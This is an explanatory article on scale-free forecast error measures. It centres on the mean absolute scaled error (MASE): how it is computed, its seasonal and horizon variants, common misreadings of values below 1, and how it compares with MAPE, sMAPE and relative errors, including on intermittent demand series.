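# Scale-free forecast errors: MASE, its failure on near-constant series, and logarithmic alternatives

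## Forecast errors and the problem of scale

A measure of forecast accuracy summarizes in one number how far a set of forecasts was from what later happened. Forecasters use such measures to choose between methods, tune a method and rank the entrants in public competitions. Measuring accuracy is fairly easy for forecasts of a single quantity, but it gets hard when one number has to cover hundreds of quantities of very different sizes, such as the sales of every product in a warehouse. The forecasting researchers Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to address this problem in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), after two decades in which other measures had repeatedly failed on ordinary data.

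### Series, errors and naive forecasts

A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly sales. To test a forecasting method, forecasters split the series in two. They fit the method to the earlier part, the training period (in-sample data), and score its forecasts on the later part, the test period (out-of-sample data). The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* says the test period is usually about 20% of the series. Forecasters score the method on separate data because a method with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still forecast badly.

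Write y for the actual value in some period and f for the forecast of it. The forecast error is y − f, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. (Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which causes trouble further on.) The mean absolute error, MAE, drops the signs and averages:

MAE = mean of |y − f|

Errors of −2, 1 and 3 units give an MAE of 2 units.

Whether an error of 2 units is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast, and the usual way to judge that is to try a very simple method on it. The naive forecast for every future value is the last value observed. It can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is in theory the best possible. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) makes this point and gives stock prices and wind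 speed as examples of series that are close to random walks. For data with a yearly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from a full season earlier, so the forecast for this July's sales is last July's sales.

The naive and seasonal naive forecasts can have very different errors. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives an example using quarterly beer production in Australia, in megalitres, with training data through 2007 and test data from 2008 onward. The naive forecast, which repeats the value from the last quarter of 2007, has an MAE of 57.4, while the seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of 13.4. Forecasting the historical average gives an MAE of 34.8, so the naive forecast is the worst of the three on this series.

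### Averaging raw errors

All three numbers are in megalitres of the same beer, so they can be compared. Now suppose a wholesaler sells about 10 garden gates and 10,000 light bulbs a month and wants one forecasting method for both.

| | MAE, gates | MAE, bulbs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 500 | 250.5 |
| Method B | 5 | 490 | 247.5 |

Method B has the lower average error, although its error on bulbs is only 2% smaller than method A's and its error on gates is five times as large, equal to half the usual level of gate sales. The gate errors hardly affect the average. If the wholesaler counts bulbs in thousands, the bulb errors become 0.5 for method A and 0.49 for method B, the averages become 0.75 and 2.745, and method A has a much lower average. The ranking reverses even though the forecasts are the same, so the average is not much use for judging them.

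The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran around 1980, compared 24 forecasting methods on up to 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, and the other 996 had little influence on them. Squaring makes this problem worse than it would be with MAE, since a series a thousand times larger can have squared errors a million times larger.

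Armstrong and Collopy also measured how reliable such rankings were. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition, split each group into five subsamples, ranked the methods separately in each subsample and checked whether the rankings agreed. Rankings based on RMSE barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, the correlation was slightly negative. Rankings based on mean percentage errors agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.50.

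### Percentage errors

The obvious repair is to divide each error by the actual value. The mean absolute percentage error is

MAPE = mean of 100 × |y − f| / |y|

For the wholesaler, method A is then off by about 10% on gates and 5% on bulbs, and method B by about 50% and 4.9%. Method A has the lower average percentage error, whatever unit the bulbs are counted in. Tofallis's *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* reports that surveys find MAPE to be the most widely used accuracy measure in business.

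Percentage errors divide by the actual value, so they cause problems when that value is zero or small. If a product sells nothing in some month, the percentage error for that month is infinite, or undefined if the forecast was also zero. If it sells one unit and the forecast was 12, the error is 1,100%, and that one month can outweigh years of good forecasts in the average. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), which reports the M-competition, left out a few series whose MAPE exceeded 1,000%. Some software skips months with zero sales. The textbook chapter *Error measures* objects that this treats the forecasts for those months as irrelevant, though they would matter to a firm that produced 1,000 units for a month without demand. Percentage errors are also meaningless on scales with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit,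 where the same error is a different percentage in each.

MAPE also gives better scores to forecasts that are too low, even when every value is well above zero. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) gives an example that *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) repeats. In it, the values of a series are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30, the midpoint, has the smallest expected absolute error, 10 units, while a forecast of 22 has an expected absolute error of 11.6. But the expected MAPE is about 38% for the forecast of 22 and 44% for the forecast of 30.

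MAPE averages absolute errors weighted by 1/y, where y is the actual value, so a miss of one unit counts five times as much when the actual value is 10 as when it is 50. The forecast f that minimizes expected MAPE has equal total weight on either side of it. If actual values are uniformly distributed between 10 and 50, then log(f/10) = log(50/f), because the integral of 1/y is a logarithm. This makes f the square root of 10 × 50, or about 22.4, which is below the median of 30. A forecaster whose bonus depends on MAPE therefore has an incentive to lower every forecast.

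For a given actual value, MAPE gives the same penalty to forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% off. The bias arises because the forecast has to be chosen before the actual value is known. Forecasts turn out too high mostly when the actual value is small, which is when an error of a given size counts most. Hyndman and Koehler got the direction of the bias backwards in 2006, writing that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. Hyndman corrected the mistake in *Errors on percentage errors*, on the blog Hyndsight, and guessed that they had been thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error.

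The choice of measure can change a practical conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes studied 412 products of a European maker of household goods, whose managers often adjusted the computer's forecasts by hand. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) from 25.0% to 20.0%. A few absurd percentages do not distort the median, but only because it does not depend on how large the errors in the upper half are, and some of those may be the costly ones. Most of the adjustments were upward, and MAPE underrates upward adjustments.

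### The "symmetric" percentage error

Swap the forecast and the actual value and MAPE changes. A forecast of 100 for an actual 150 is 33% off, and a forecast of 150 for an actual 100 is 50% off. J. Scott Armstrong in 1985 and Makridakis in 1993 proposed to get rid of this by dividing by the average of the two numbers. The usual form of the result, the symmetric MAPE, is

sMAPE = mean of 200 × |y − f| / (y + f)

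Both of the forecasts just mentioned now score 40%. But errors of equal size above and below a fixed actual value, which MAPE scores equally, now score differently. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%.

When the actual value is zero, MAPE is undefined and sMAPE is useless, because it is 200% whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, sMAPE is undefined too. With data that can be negative, sMAPE can itself be negative, even though it is meant to average absolute errors. For example, an actual value of −2 and a forecast of 1 make the denominator −1 and the score −600%. Some authors prevent this by putting absolute values in the denominator, so at least three definitions of sMAPE are in circulation. They agree as long as all data and forecasts are non-negative. In the third Makridakis competition some forecasts were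 negative, and Hyndsight reports that none of the definitions reproduces the published results.

### Ratios to the naive error

Percentages deal with size and ignore difficulty. A 5% error is poor on a series that never moves by more than 1% and excellent on one that doubles and halves. Armstrong and Collopy therefore proposed to divide each error by the error of the naive forecast for the same period. With b for that benchmark forecast, the relative absolute error is

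RAE = |y − f| / |y − b|

In one example, the method forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115. The errors are 5 and 10, so the RAE is 0.5, meaning the method's error is half that of the naive forecast. Forecasters can combine many such ratios by taking their median (MdRAE) or their geometric mean (GMRAE), which is the exponential of their average logarithm.

The subsample test gave good evidence for GMRAE and MdRAE. Their rankings had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.58, somewhat better than MAPE's. The gap was wide for one-year-ahead forecasts of annual series, where Armstrong and Collopy calculated that ranking by GMRAE on 18 series was as reliable as ranking by MAPE on 49 or by RMSE on 170. They recommended GMRAE for tuning a method and MdRAE for choosing between methods when few series are available.

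But the denominator is now the naive forecast's error, which is zero for a one-step forecast whenever a value repeats. The ratio is then infinite, or undefined if the other method was also exactly right. Because the GMRAE is a geometric mean, a single infinite ratio makes it infinite, and a single perfect forecast by the method under test makes it zero, which would rank that method first however large its other errors were. To avoid this, Armstrong and Collopy clipped the ratios, replacing anything below 0.01 with 0.01 and anything above 10 with 10, though they admitted that the proper limits were open to question. Clipping is tolerable if zero errors are rare, as in Davydenko and Fildes's data on household goods, where under 1% of the statistical forecasts had no error. In an intermittent series, which has many zeros and an occasional sale, exact forecasts are so common that Davydenko and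 Fildes say relative errors become impossible to use.

### The case of 2006

By the time Hyndman and Koehler took up the subject, all these measures had been used in forecasting competitions. The M-competition reported five: MAPE, mean squared error, the median absolute percentage error, each method's average rank, and "percentage better", the share of cases in which one method beat another. The M3-competition, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000, covered 3,003 series. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page lists the competition's measures as sMAPE, the median of the symmetric percentage errors, MdRAE, average rank and percentage better.

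Hyndman and Koehler recommended none of these measures. Average ranks depend on how many methods are compared, and neither ranks nor "percentage better" show how large the errors are. A method that wins narrowly nine times and fails disastrously the tenth scores well on both. They used examples to argue against the other measures, running four simple methods on three real series and tabulating what each measure gave. The methods were the historical mean, the naive forecast and two kinds of exponential smoothing, which average past values with more weight on recent ones.

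One example is series N0472 from the M3-competition, which contains consecutive observations with the same value. Percentage errors are defined for this series because all the M3 data are positive. But the naive error is zero wherever a value repeats, so ratios that divide by it fail. Even the naive forecast measured against itself, which should score exactly 1, gives zero divided by zero.

Another was the monthly log returns of Walt Disney shares. A log return is the logarithm of the ratio between this month's price and last month's, so it is zero if the price has not moved and negative if it has fallen. Here the percentage measures fail. A month with a zero return has no percentage error at all, a month with a return close to zero can have an enormous one, and sMAPE can come out negative. (The third series, sales of a lubricant, also contains zeros.)

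These are only three series, and they were chosen to make a point, but they are hardly unusual. Prices and stock levels repeat, returns change sign, and slow-moving products go unsold for months. Researchers have also been slow to learn the lesson. Hewamalage and colleagues still regularly came across papers at leading machine-learning conferences that applied MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1.

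Another candidate, the relative MAE, divides a method's MAE over the whole test period by the MAE of a benchmark forecast over the same period. If the benchmark forecasts one value exactly, the ratio is still defined, because the benchmark's other errors keep its MAE above zero. Hyndman and Koehler objected that such a measure needs several forecasts on the same series, and often there is only one. With one forecast and one actual value, the relative MAE equals the RAE.

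Forecast errors therefore needed a different divisor. It had to be in the units of the series, so that errors from different series, such as gates and bulbs, could be averaged together, and it had to be available even for a single forecast. The remaining question was whether such a divisor could also be nonzero when one actual value was zero or one naive forecast was exactly right.

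## How MASE is calculated and how to read a value

MASE, proposed by Hyndman and Koehler, divides the test errors by the naive forecast's average error over the training period, so it expresses them as multiples of that average. A single zero or repeated value cannot make the divisor zero, because the average covers the whole training period.

### The formula

Call the training values y(1) to y(T). The calculation starts with the size of the change from each value to the next. There are T − 1 such changes, and their average is the naive scale:

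Q = mean of |y(t) − y(t − 1)|, for t = 2 to T

Each change is also the naive forecast's error at that step, so Q is the MAE of the one-step naive forecast over the training period.

The next step is to divide each test error by Q, which gives a scaled error, (y − f) / Q. A scaled error of −0.5 means that the forecast was too high by half the average change in the training data. MASE is the mean of the scaled errors with their signs removed:

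MASE = mean of |y − f| / Q = (MAE over the test period) / Q

Since Q is the same for every test period value, it makes no difference whether one divides before averaging or after.

Hyndman defended the choice of the training period in a companion article for practitioners, *Another look at forecast-accuracy metrics for intermittent demand* (2006). Training data are always available, because without them there would be no forecast. They also usually contain more observations than the test period, so their average change is less likely to be zero. The developers of tidymodels, a collection of R packages for statistical modelling, add that a test period may be only one or two values long, which can make the naive error impossible to compute there. (If the training values never change, Q is zero and MASE is undefined.)

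### Seasonal series

With lag 1, the naive scale of a strongly seasonal series mostly reflects the seasonal pattern. Suppose a shop's quarterly sales are 10, 20, 30 and 20 in one year and 12, 22, 32 and 22 in the next. The seven changes from quarter to quarter average 9.7 in size, but each quarter differs from the same quarter a year earlier by only 2. A forecast with an MAE of 3 would have a MASE of 0.31 with lag 1, which looks excellent, but it is worse than repeating the figure from the same quarter of the previous year, which was off by 2 in training.

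The seasonal form of MASE therefore uses the seasonal naive forecast. If a season lasts m periods,

Q = mean of |y(t) − y(t − m)|, for t = m + 1 to T

and the rest of the calculation stays the same. There are now T − m differences to average, and the forecast with an MAE of 3 scores 1.5. The usual lags are 12 for monthly data and 4 for quarterly data. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a neural network for forecasting, uses 24 for hourly data and 7 for daily data. Lag 1 is the special case m = 1.

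Hyndman and Koehler used lag 1 when they applied MASE to the M3 data. The organizers of the next Makridakis competition, M4, switched to the seasonal lag, which *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls the more appropriate benchmark for seasonal series. Some evaluations use both. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that use background information as well as past values, uses the seasonal lag in the denominator when the history is longer than one season, and lag 1 otherwise.

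### A worked example

Hyndman's article for practitioners illustrates the calculation with the lubricant series, three years of monthly sales of a product sold in large containers. The first two years (months 1 to 24) are the training period, and the third (months 25 to 36) is the test period. The firm sold nothing except in these eleven months:

| Month | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 29 | 32 | 34 |
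|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers sold | 2 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 24 training values give 23 changes. Ten are zero, and the others are 2, 2, 1, 1, 11, 11, 2, 2, 6, 3, 3, 7 and 7. They sum to 58, so Q is 58/23, or 2.52 containers.

The last training value is zero, so the naive forecast is zero for every month of the third year. It is wrong in four months, by 3, 1, 1 and 1. Its MAE is 6/12, or 0.5, and its MASE is 0.5/2.52, or 0.20.

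Hyndman compared this with three other forecasts, each the same number for all twelve months. The first was the mean of the training data, 32/24 or 1.33 containers a month. The second came from simple exponential smoothing. The third came from Croston's method, which is meant for intermittent series. It smooths the size of the non-zero sales and the interval between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval.

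| Method | Forecast per month | Test MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Exponential smoothing | about 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Training mean | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Croston's method | 1.36 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The naive forecast does best because eight of the twelve test months had no sales. The method designed for such data does worst, by a small margin.

With so few sales, Q depends heavily on individual months. The month with 11 sales accounts for 22 of the 58 units of change. If the firm had sold 1 container that month, Q would have been 38/23, or 1.65, and the same naive forecast would have scored 0.30 on the same test data.

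### Why a value below 1 is not a win over the naive forecast

All four methods in the table have a MASE below 1, even though three of them were less accurate than the naive forecast in the test period. This is possible because a value below 1 means that the method's test errors were smaller, on average, than the naive forecast's errors in training. MASE does not use the naive forecast's test errors.

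Multiplying and dividing by the naive forecast's test MAE separates the two things that MASE combines:

MASE = (method's test MAE / naive test MAE) × (naive test MAE / Q)

The first factor is the relative MAE, which compares the two forecasts on the same data. The second is the naive forecast's own MASE, which depends on how much harder or easier the test period was to forecast than the training period. In the lubricant series, this second factor is 0.20 because the largest sale in the third year was 3 containers, compared with 11 and 7 in the earlier years. The training mean therefore gets a MASE of 0.44 even though its relative MAE is 2.2, meaning that its errors were more than twice those of the naive forecast.

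The lubricant series is an extreme case, but the same thing happens on ordinary data. R-bloggers' *«smooth» package for R. Common ground. Part II. Estimators* shows an exponential smoothing model with a MASE of 0.855 and a relative MAE of 1.047. The model's test errors were about 14% smaller than the naive forecast's errors in training and about 5% larger than the naive forecast's errors in the test period. Dividing the MASE by the relative MAE gives the naive forecast's own MASE, 0.82, so the model scores below 1 only because the test period was somewhat easier to forecast than the training period.

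The opposite reading is common. According to Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, part of a forecasting library's documentation, a MASE of 0.8 means a model is 20% better than the seasonal naive baseline. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) correctly defines the denominator as the seasonal naive error in the training data, but then treats values below 1 as an improvement over the seasonal naive forecast without saying in which period. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* has the same loose wording. This wording can mislead because the naive forecast's MASE can differ from 1 on test data. It only has to be 1 on the training data, where the naive forecast's error is divided by itself.

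*Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (Catt, 2026) shows how much the seasonal naive forecast's test score can vary. Catt scored forecasts of 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition, up to 18 months ahead, using a lag-12 denominator. He sorted the series into ten groups by how much information a value carries about later ones. The seasonal naive forecast had a median MASE of 0.839 in the least predictable group and 1.235 in the most predictable group.

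So the seasonal naive forecast looks worst on the series that are easiest to predict. Catt attributes this to the denominator. If the seasonal pattern was very regular in training, the seasonal naive errors there were small, and dividing by them inflates the test score even if the test errors are also small. For the other methods, the median fell on the more predictable series, from 0.731 to 0.516 for exponential smoothing and from 0.780 to 0.490 for a neural network called N-BEATS. On a series where the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.235, a model with a MASE of 1.1 has beaten it by 11%, but anyone who uses 1 as the cutoff would reject the model.

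Comparing a method's MASE with that of the naive forecast on the same test data shows whether the method beat the naive forecast. Q cancels in the ratio of the two values, which leaves the relative MAE.

### Why long horizons push values above 1

The lag-1 denominator measures how hard it is to forecast one step ahead. Test forecasts usually reach further, and errors tend to grow with the number of steps. When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to the M3 data, they plotted it separately for each number of steps ahead and explained that a value of 2 means the test errors were about twice as large as the one-step naive errors in training. It does not mean that the method was half as good as a naive forecast made the same number of steps ahead.

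A random walk shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. After h steps the walk has moved, on average, √h times as far as after one step, so the expected error of the naive forecast at distance h is √h × Q if the training period is long. Averaging √h over the whole horizon gives the MASE to expect from the naive forecast:

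| Steps forecast | Expected MASE on a random walk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 2.9 |
| 512 | about 15 |

The naive forecast is the best possible one for a random walk, so even a forecaster who understands the series perfectly can have a MASE of 2.9 on an 18-month forecast.

In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) tested large neural networks on horizons of 32 to 512 steps, the longest in the table, and computed MASE with a lag-1 denominator. They warn that MASE will exceed 1 in most cases under these conditions, even for a model that predicts well. Real series rarely drift as far as a random walk, so MASE may not reach 15, but a value of 1 is not a meaningful threshold at these horizons.

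Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same problem and a solution that they trace to Hyndman and Koehler. The denominator can average the naive forecast's training errors over the same horizon as the test, instead of using one-step errors. For a 12-month forecast, one would use the naive method to forecast 12 months ahead from each starting point in the training period, then average all the errors. On a random walk, this would bring the expected score back to about 1. They concede that this version is more complicated to program and that the result may be harder to explain. The one-step version remains the usual one.

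A seasonal denominator partly accounts for the forecast horizon. With monthly data and lag 12, every error in the denominator, Q, comes from a forecast that used a value 12 months old. A seasonal naive forecast for any of the next 12 months also uses a value 12 months old, so for the first year the forecasts behind the numerator and denominator are equally hard. From the 13th month on, the forecast uses values at least two years old, and its errors can grow relative to Q.

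### When two values are comparable

MASE is safe for comparing methods on a single series if they forecast the same test values and use the same Q. The denominator Q then cancels, so the ratio of their MASEs equals the ratio of their MAEs. Comparing MASEs from different evaluations can be misleading because the test values or Q may differ.

The lag is the first thing to check, because the same forecast in the quarterly example scored 0.31 with lag 1 and 1.5 with lag 4. Hewamalage and colleagues rule out comparing values across datasets if the benchmark forecast differs. They also rule out comparing values across horizons, for the reason just given. A MASE of 1.8 over six steps and one of 2.9 over eighteen could be equally good performances.

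A short training period makes Q imprecise. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on simulated series, where the same process can be run repeatedly. With 24 months of training data and lag 12, Q is calculated from only 12 differences. On one seasonal process, the standard deviation of Q between runs was 33% of its mean with 24 months of data, compared with 9% with 200 months. At 24 months, chance alone could easily move a MASE from 0.8 to 1.1. Longer histories do not always help, since on another process the variation was 34% to 44% at every length. The study's statistical tests use differences and ratios between methods on the same simulated series, and the ratios are much less affected by this variation.

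A long training period can also include old data that no longer reflect how the series behaves. Suppose a growing business's monthly sales changed by about 1 unit in the first 50 months and by about 10 in the next 50. Q is about 5.5 over the full history and about 10 over the last 50 months, so a forecast with an MAE of 8 scores 1.45 with the full history and 0.8 with the shorter one. This issue comes up whenever researchers vary how much history a model may use. Vilhes and colleagues compute Q over the 128, 256 or 512 values that the model receives, so the same forecast of the same series could get a different score at each length.

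*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tests forecasting models on altered copies of real series to see how they cope with particular changes. The altered copies keep the Q of the original series, because an alteration that made the history more variable would otherwise raise Q and improve a forecast's score even if the forecast were no better.

### Denominators from the test period

Some software, such as the MASE function in yardstick, the tidymodels package for measuring accuracy, computes the naive error from the actual test values by default instead of taking Q from the training period. The function receives only those values and the forecasts, so users who want the original measure have to calculate Q from the training period themselves and pass it in as *mae_train*.

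On the lubricant series, the test values change by a total of 10 units over 11 steps, so the denominator is 0.91 instead of 2.52 and every score is 2.8 times as high. The naive forecast scores 0.55, exponential smoothing about 0.92, the training mean 1.22 and Croston's method 1.25. The ranking is unchanged, but the training mean and Croston's method now score above 1.

With a test-period denominator, a MASE of 1 separates methods that beat the naive forecast from those that lose to it only when the forecasts are one-step. The naive forecast in the denominator uses each month's actual value to predict the next month, while a method that forecasts twelve months at once can use none of those values. A naive forecast for all twelve months at once predicts zero for the whole year in this example, and its MASE is 0.55, not 1.

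MASE also depends heavily on the order of the data, as an example on the yardstick help page shows. The example scores predictions of the solubility of chemical compounds, which are not a time series, and gets a MASE of 3.56. Ten random samples of 100 rows from the same table give values between 0.216 and 0.267, about 15 times lower, although the predictions are no better. Neighbouring rows in the original table probably have similar solubilities, which makes the naive error tiny, while random sampling puts unlike compounds next to each other and makes it larger. The documentation tells users to put their observations in order of time, but the function returns a number for any order.

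Published papers calculate MASE with both kinds of denominator. *TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 16 steps ahead and divides by the lag-1 changes within those 16 steps. It describes this as how the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval uses MASE. *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, which follows GIFT-Eval in how it averages scores, divides by seasonal differences in the history before the forecast. A MASE of 0.9 in one paper is therefore on a different scale from a MASE of 0.9 in the other, and readers can find this out only from the formulas in the appendices.

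## What "scale-free" and "symmetric" mean, and what MASE rewards

Changing the units of the data doesn't change MASE, whichever period the naive errors come from. The proof is short, and it also shows where percentage errors fail.

### Why the units cancel

Suppose every value y of a series becomes ay + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number, and every forecast f becomes af + b. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. Each test error becomes

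(ay + b) − (af + b) = a(y − f)

and each change in the training period becomes

(ay(t) + b) − (ay(t − m) + b) = a(y(t) − y(t − m))

The b drops out of both lines. The test MAE and the naive scale Q are both multiplied by a, so the factor a cancels when we divide the MAE by Q.

MAPE divides a|y − f| by |ay + b|. When b is zero, a cancels here too and MAPE is scale-free, but a nonzero b stays in the denominator and changes the percentage. A forecast of 12 °C for a day that turns out to be 10 °C is 20% off. The same forecast is 7.2% off in Fahrenheit and 0.7% off in kelvins. If temperatures in the training period changed by 2.5 °C a day on average, the absolute scaled error is 0.8 on all three scales.

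Shifts also matter for data with a true zero. Suppose a shop that sells about 20 units a month has always had a standing order for another 980 a month. Including the standing order makes the series no harder or easier to forecast and leaves the errors in units unchanged. MASE stays the same, but MAPE falls to about a fiftieth of its previous value.

The proof requires the same a and b for the whole series. Converting each month's sales into dollars at that month's exchange rate can change MASE because it multiplies each value by a different number. The forecasts must also undergo the same transformation as the data, which doesn't happen with every method. For example, when a constant is added to every value in the series, the forecasts from a model that multiplies by seasonal factors don't all rise by that constant. MASE can then change, but only because of this difference in the forecasts.

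Forecasters were slow to ask for scale-free measures. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners most often chose RMSE, which depends on the data's units, to draw general conclusions about forecasting methods.

### Symmetry

People who call MASE symmetric usually mean two things. First, MASE ignores the sign of the error, so a forecast that is too high gets the same penalty as one that is too low by the same amount. Second, MASE divides every error by the same Q, so an error of a given size gets the same penalty whether the series is high or low. The "symmetric" MAPE has neither property. Its name refers only to the fact that swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves it unchanged.

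| | MAPE | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for errors above and below a given actual value | yes | no | yes |
| Same penalty at high and low points of the series | no | no | yes |
| Same score if forecast and actual value trade places | no | yes | yes |
| Unchanged by multiplying the data | yes | yes | yes |
| Unchanged by adding a constant | no | no | yes |

Treating high and low points equally matters for a series such as electricity demand, where the grid operator worries about the peaks. Hewamalage and colleagues show a seasonal series on which a large miss at a peak and a small miss in a trough get about the same percentage error. MASE counts the miss at the peak as larger, in proportion to its size in megawatts.

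Chen and others (2017), cited by Hewamalage and colleagues, argue instead that the size of an error should relate to the level of the series at that moment, and that one constant is a poor divisor when the level changes a lot. If sales grow from 10 to 1,000 units within the test period, an error of 10 units is 100% of sales at the start and 1% at the end, yet MASE gives it the same weight. This rarely matters much over a short test period.

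A penalty that is symmetric in either sense may not match the harm an error does. A hospital that runs out of a drug, for example, is worse off than one with a few boxes too many. The symmetry also applies only to single errors, and averaging MASE over many series gives unequal weight to gains and losses in accuracy.

### Testing whether a difference is luck

When two methods are compared, one will nearly always have the lower MASE, but the difference may be due to chance. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each test observation, the test subtracts the second method's loss from the first's, then divides the average of these differences by its estimated standard error. The loss may be the squared error, the absolute error or something else. If the two methods are equally accurate and the sample is large, the result follows a standard normal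 distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The normal distribution comes from the central limit theorem, which requires losses with a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, points out that many popular losses do not meet this condition. Absolute percentage errors, their "symmetric" version and relative errors have a denominator that changes each period and can come arbitrarily close to zero. Their variance can be infinite, and then their average does not approach a normal distribution as the test period grows. Absolute scaled errors are absolute errors divided by one fixed number, so their mean and variance are finite whenever those of the absolute errors are.

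Franses checked this by simulation. Each simulated series had 2,000 observations of y = 5x₁ + 5x₂ plus a little noise, where x₁ and x₂ were random draws. One model forecast y from x₁ alone and the other from x₂ alone, so by construction they were equally accurate. Franses fitted both to the first 1,000 observations, forecast one step ahead, added an observation and refitted, until each model had 1,000 forecasts. He then calculated the test statistic with six losses and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. In one version x₁ and x₂ both had a mean of 0, and in the other their means were 10 and −10.

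The 10,000 statistics followed the standard normal distribution with squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors. Their distributions were far from standard normal with relative errors and the two percentage errors, and also differed between the two versions, so a forecaster could not just replace 1.96 with another threshold.

These results support MASE less than they may seem to. On a single series, Q divides both the average difference and its standard error, so scaling the absolute errors leaves the test statistic unchanged. The simulations also put percentage errors at a disadvantage, because y has a mean of zero in both versions (5 × 10 and 5 × (−10) cancel) and percentage errors behave worst near zero. For a product whose sales never fall below 500 units, percentage errors would have a finite variance and the test could work well enough.

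### The median wins

Because Q is fixed within a series, the forecast with the lowest expected MASE is also the one with the lowest expected absolute error, which is the median of the possible outcomes. Raising a forecast by a small amount increases the error by that amount for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. The expected error therefore falls as the forecast moves toward the side with more than half of the outcomes, until it reaches the median.

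If a product sells nothing on more than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, and a forecaster who can't predict which days will be busy gets the best score by forecasting zero every day. Suppose a product sells 10 units on four days out of ten and none on the other six, an average of 4 units a day. Forecasting 4 has an expected absolute error of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 units, while forecasting 0 has an expected absolute error of 4. If the product sold 1,000 units on its busy days, forecasting the average would have an expected error of 480 and forecasting zero 400, which is the same ratio. The book chapter *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* quotes the forecasting consultant Steve Morlidge on this point, and adds that zero is probably the wrong forecast for planning stock.

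Strictly speaking, zero is the correct forecast under this measure because it is the median, the number equally likely to be too high or too low, or as near to that as the data allow. But a stock planner needs to know how much will sell on average, or how much to hold so that stock rarely runs out, and the median gives neither.

### Rankings on intermittent series

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, tested how often error measures go wrong in this way. To judge the measures, they assumed that the correct ranking on intermittent data puts Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the all-zero forecast last. They chose this ranking because Croston's method has stayed popular for decades and leading commercial forecasting software uses versions of it, but they accepted that other researchers might disagree.

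In their simulations, a product had a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 of selling in each period. Order sizes were either almost always one unit or "lumpy", meaning mostly small with an occasional large order. Each simulation covered 100,000 periods, and the MAEs were as follows.

| Simulated sales | Exponential smoothing | Croston's method | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of periods, single units | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.201 |
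| 50% of periods, single units | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20% of periods, lumpy | 1.257 | 1.232 | 0.772 |
| 50% of periods, lumpy | 2.380 | 2.287 | 1.938 |

The all-zero forecast has the lowest error in three of the four cases. The fourth is practically a tie, because when outcomes of 0 and 1 are equally likely, every forecast between them has an expected error of 0.5. Prestwich and colleagues did not calculate MASE separately, but it gives the same rankings because dividing by Q cannot change the order of the methods on a given series.

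Mean squared error put the three methods in the expected order in all four cases. In a further experiment, sales came in streaks, with a 70% chance that a period would be like the one before, and mean squared error ranked exponential smoothing ahead of Croston's method, 0.245 to 0.264. Exponential smoothing probably was the better method for those data, because recent sales help to predict the next period when sales come in streaks, and Croston's method updates its forecast only after a sale, whereas exponential smoothing updates every period. Prestwich and colleagues count the ranking as an error by the measure, but it looks more like a weakness in their assumption.

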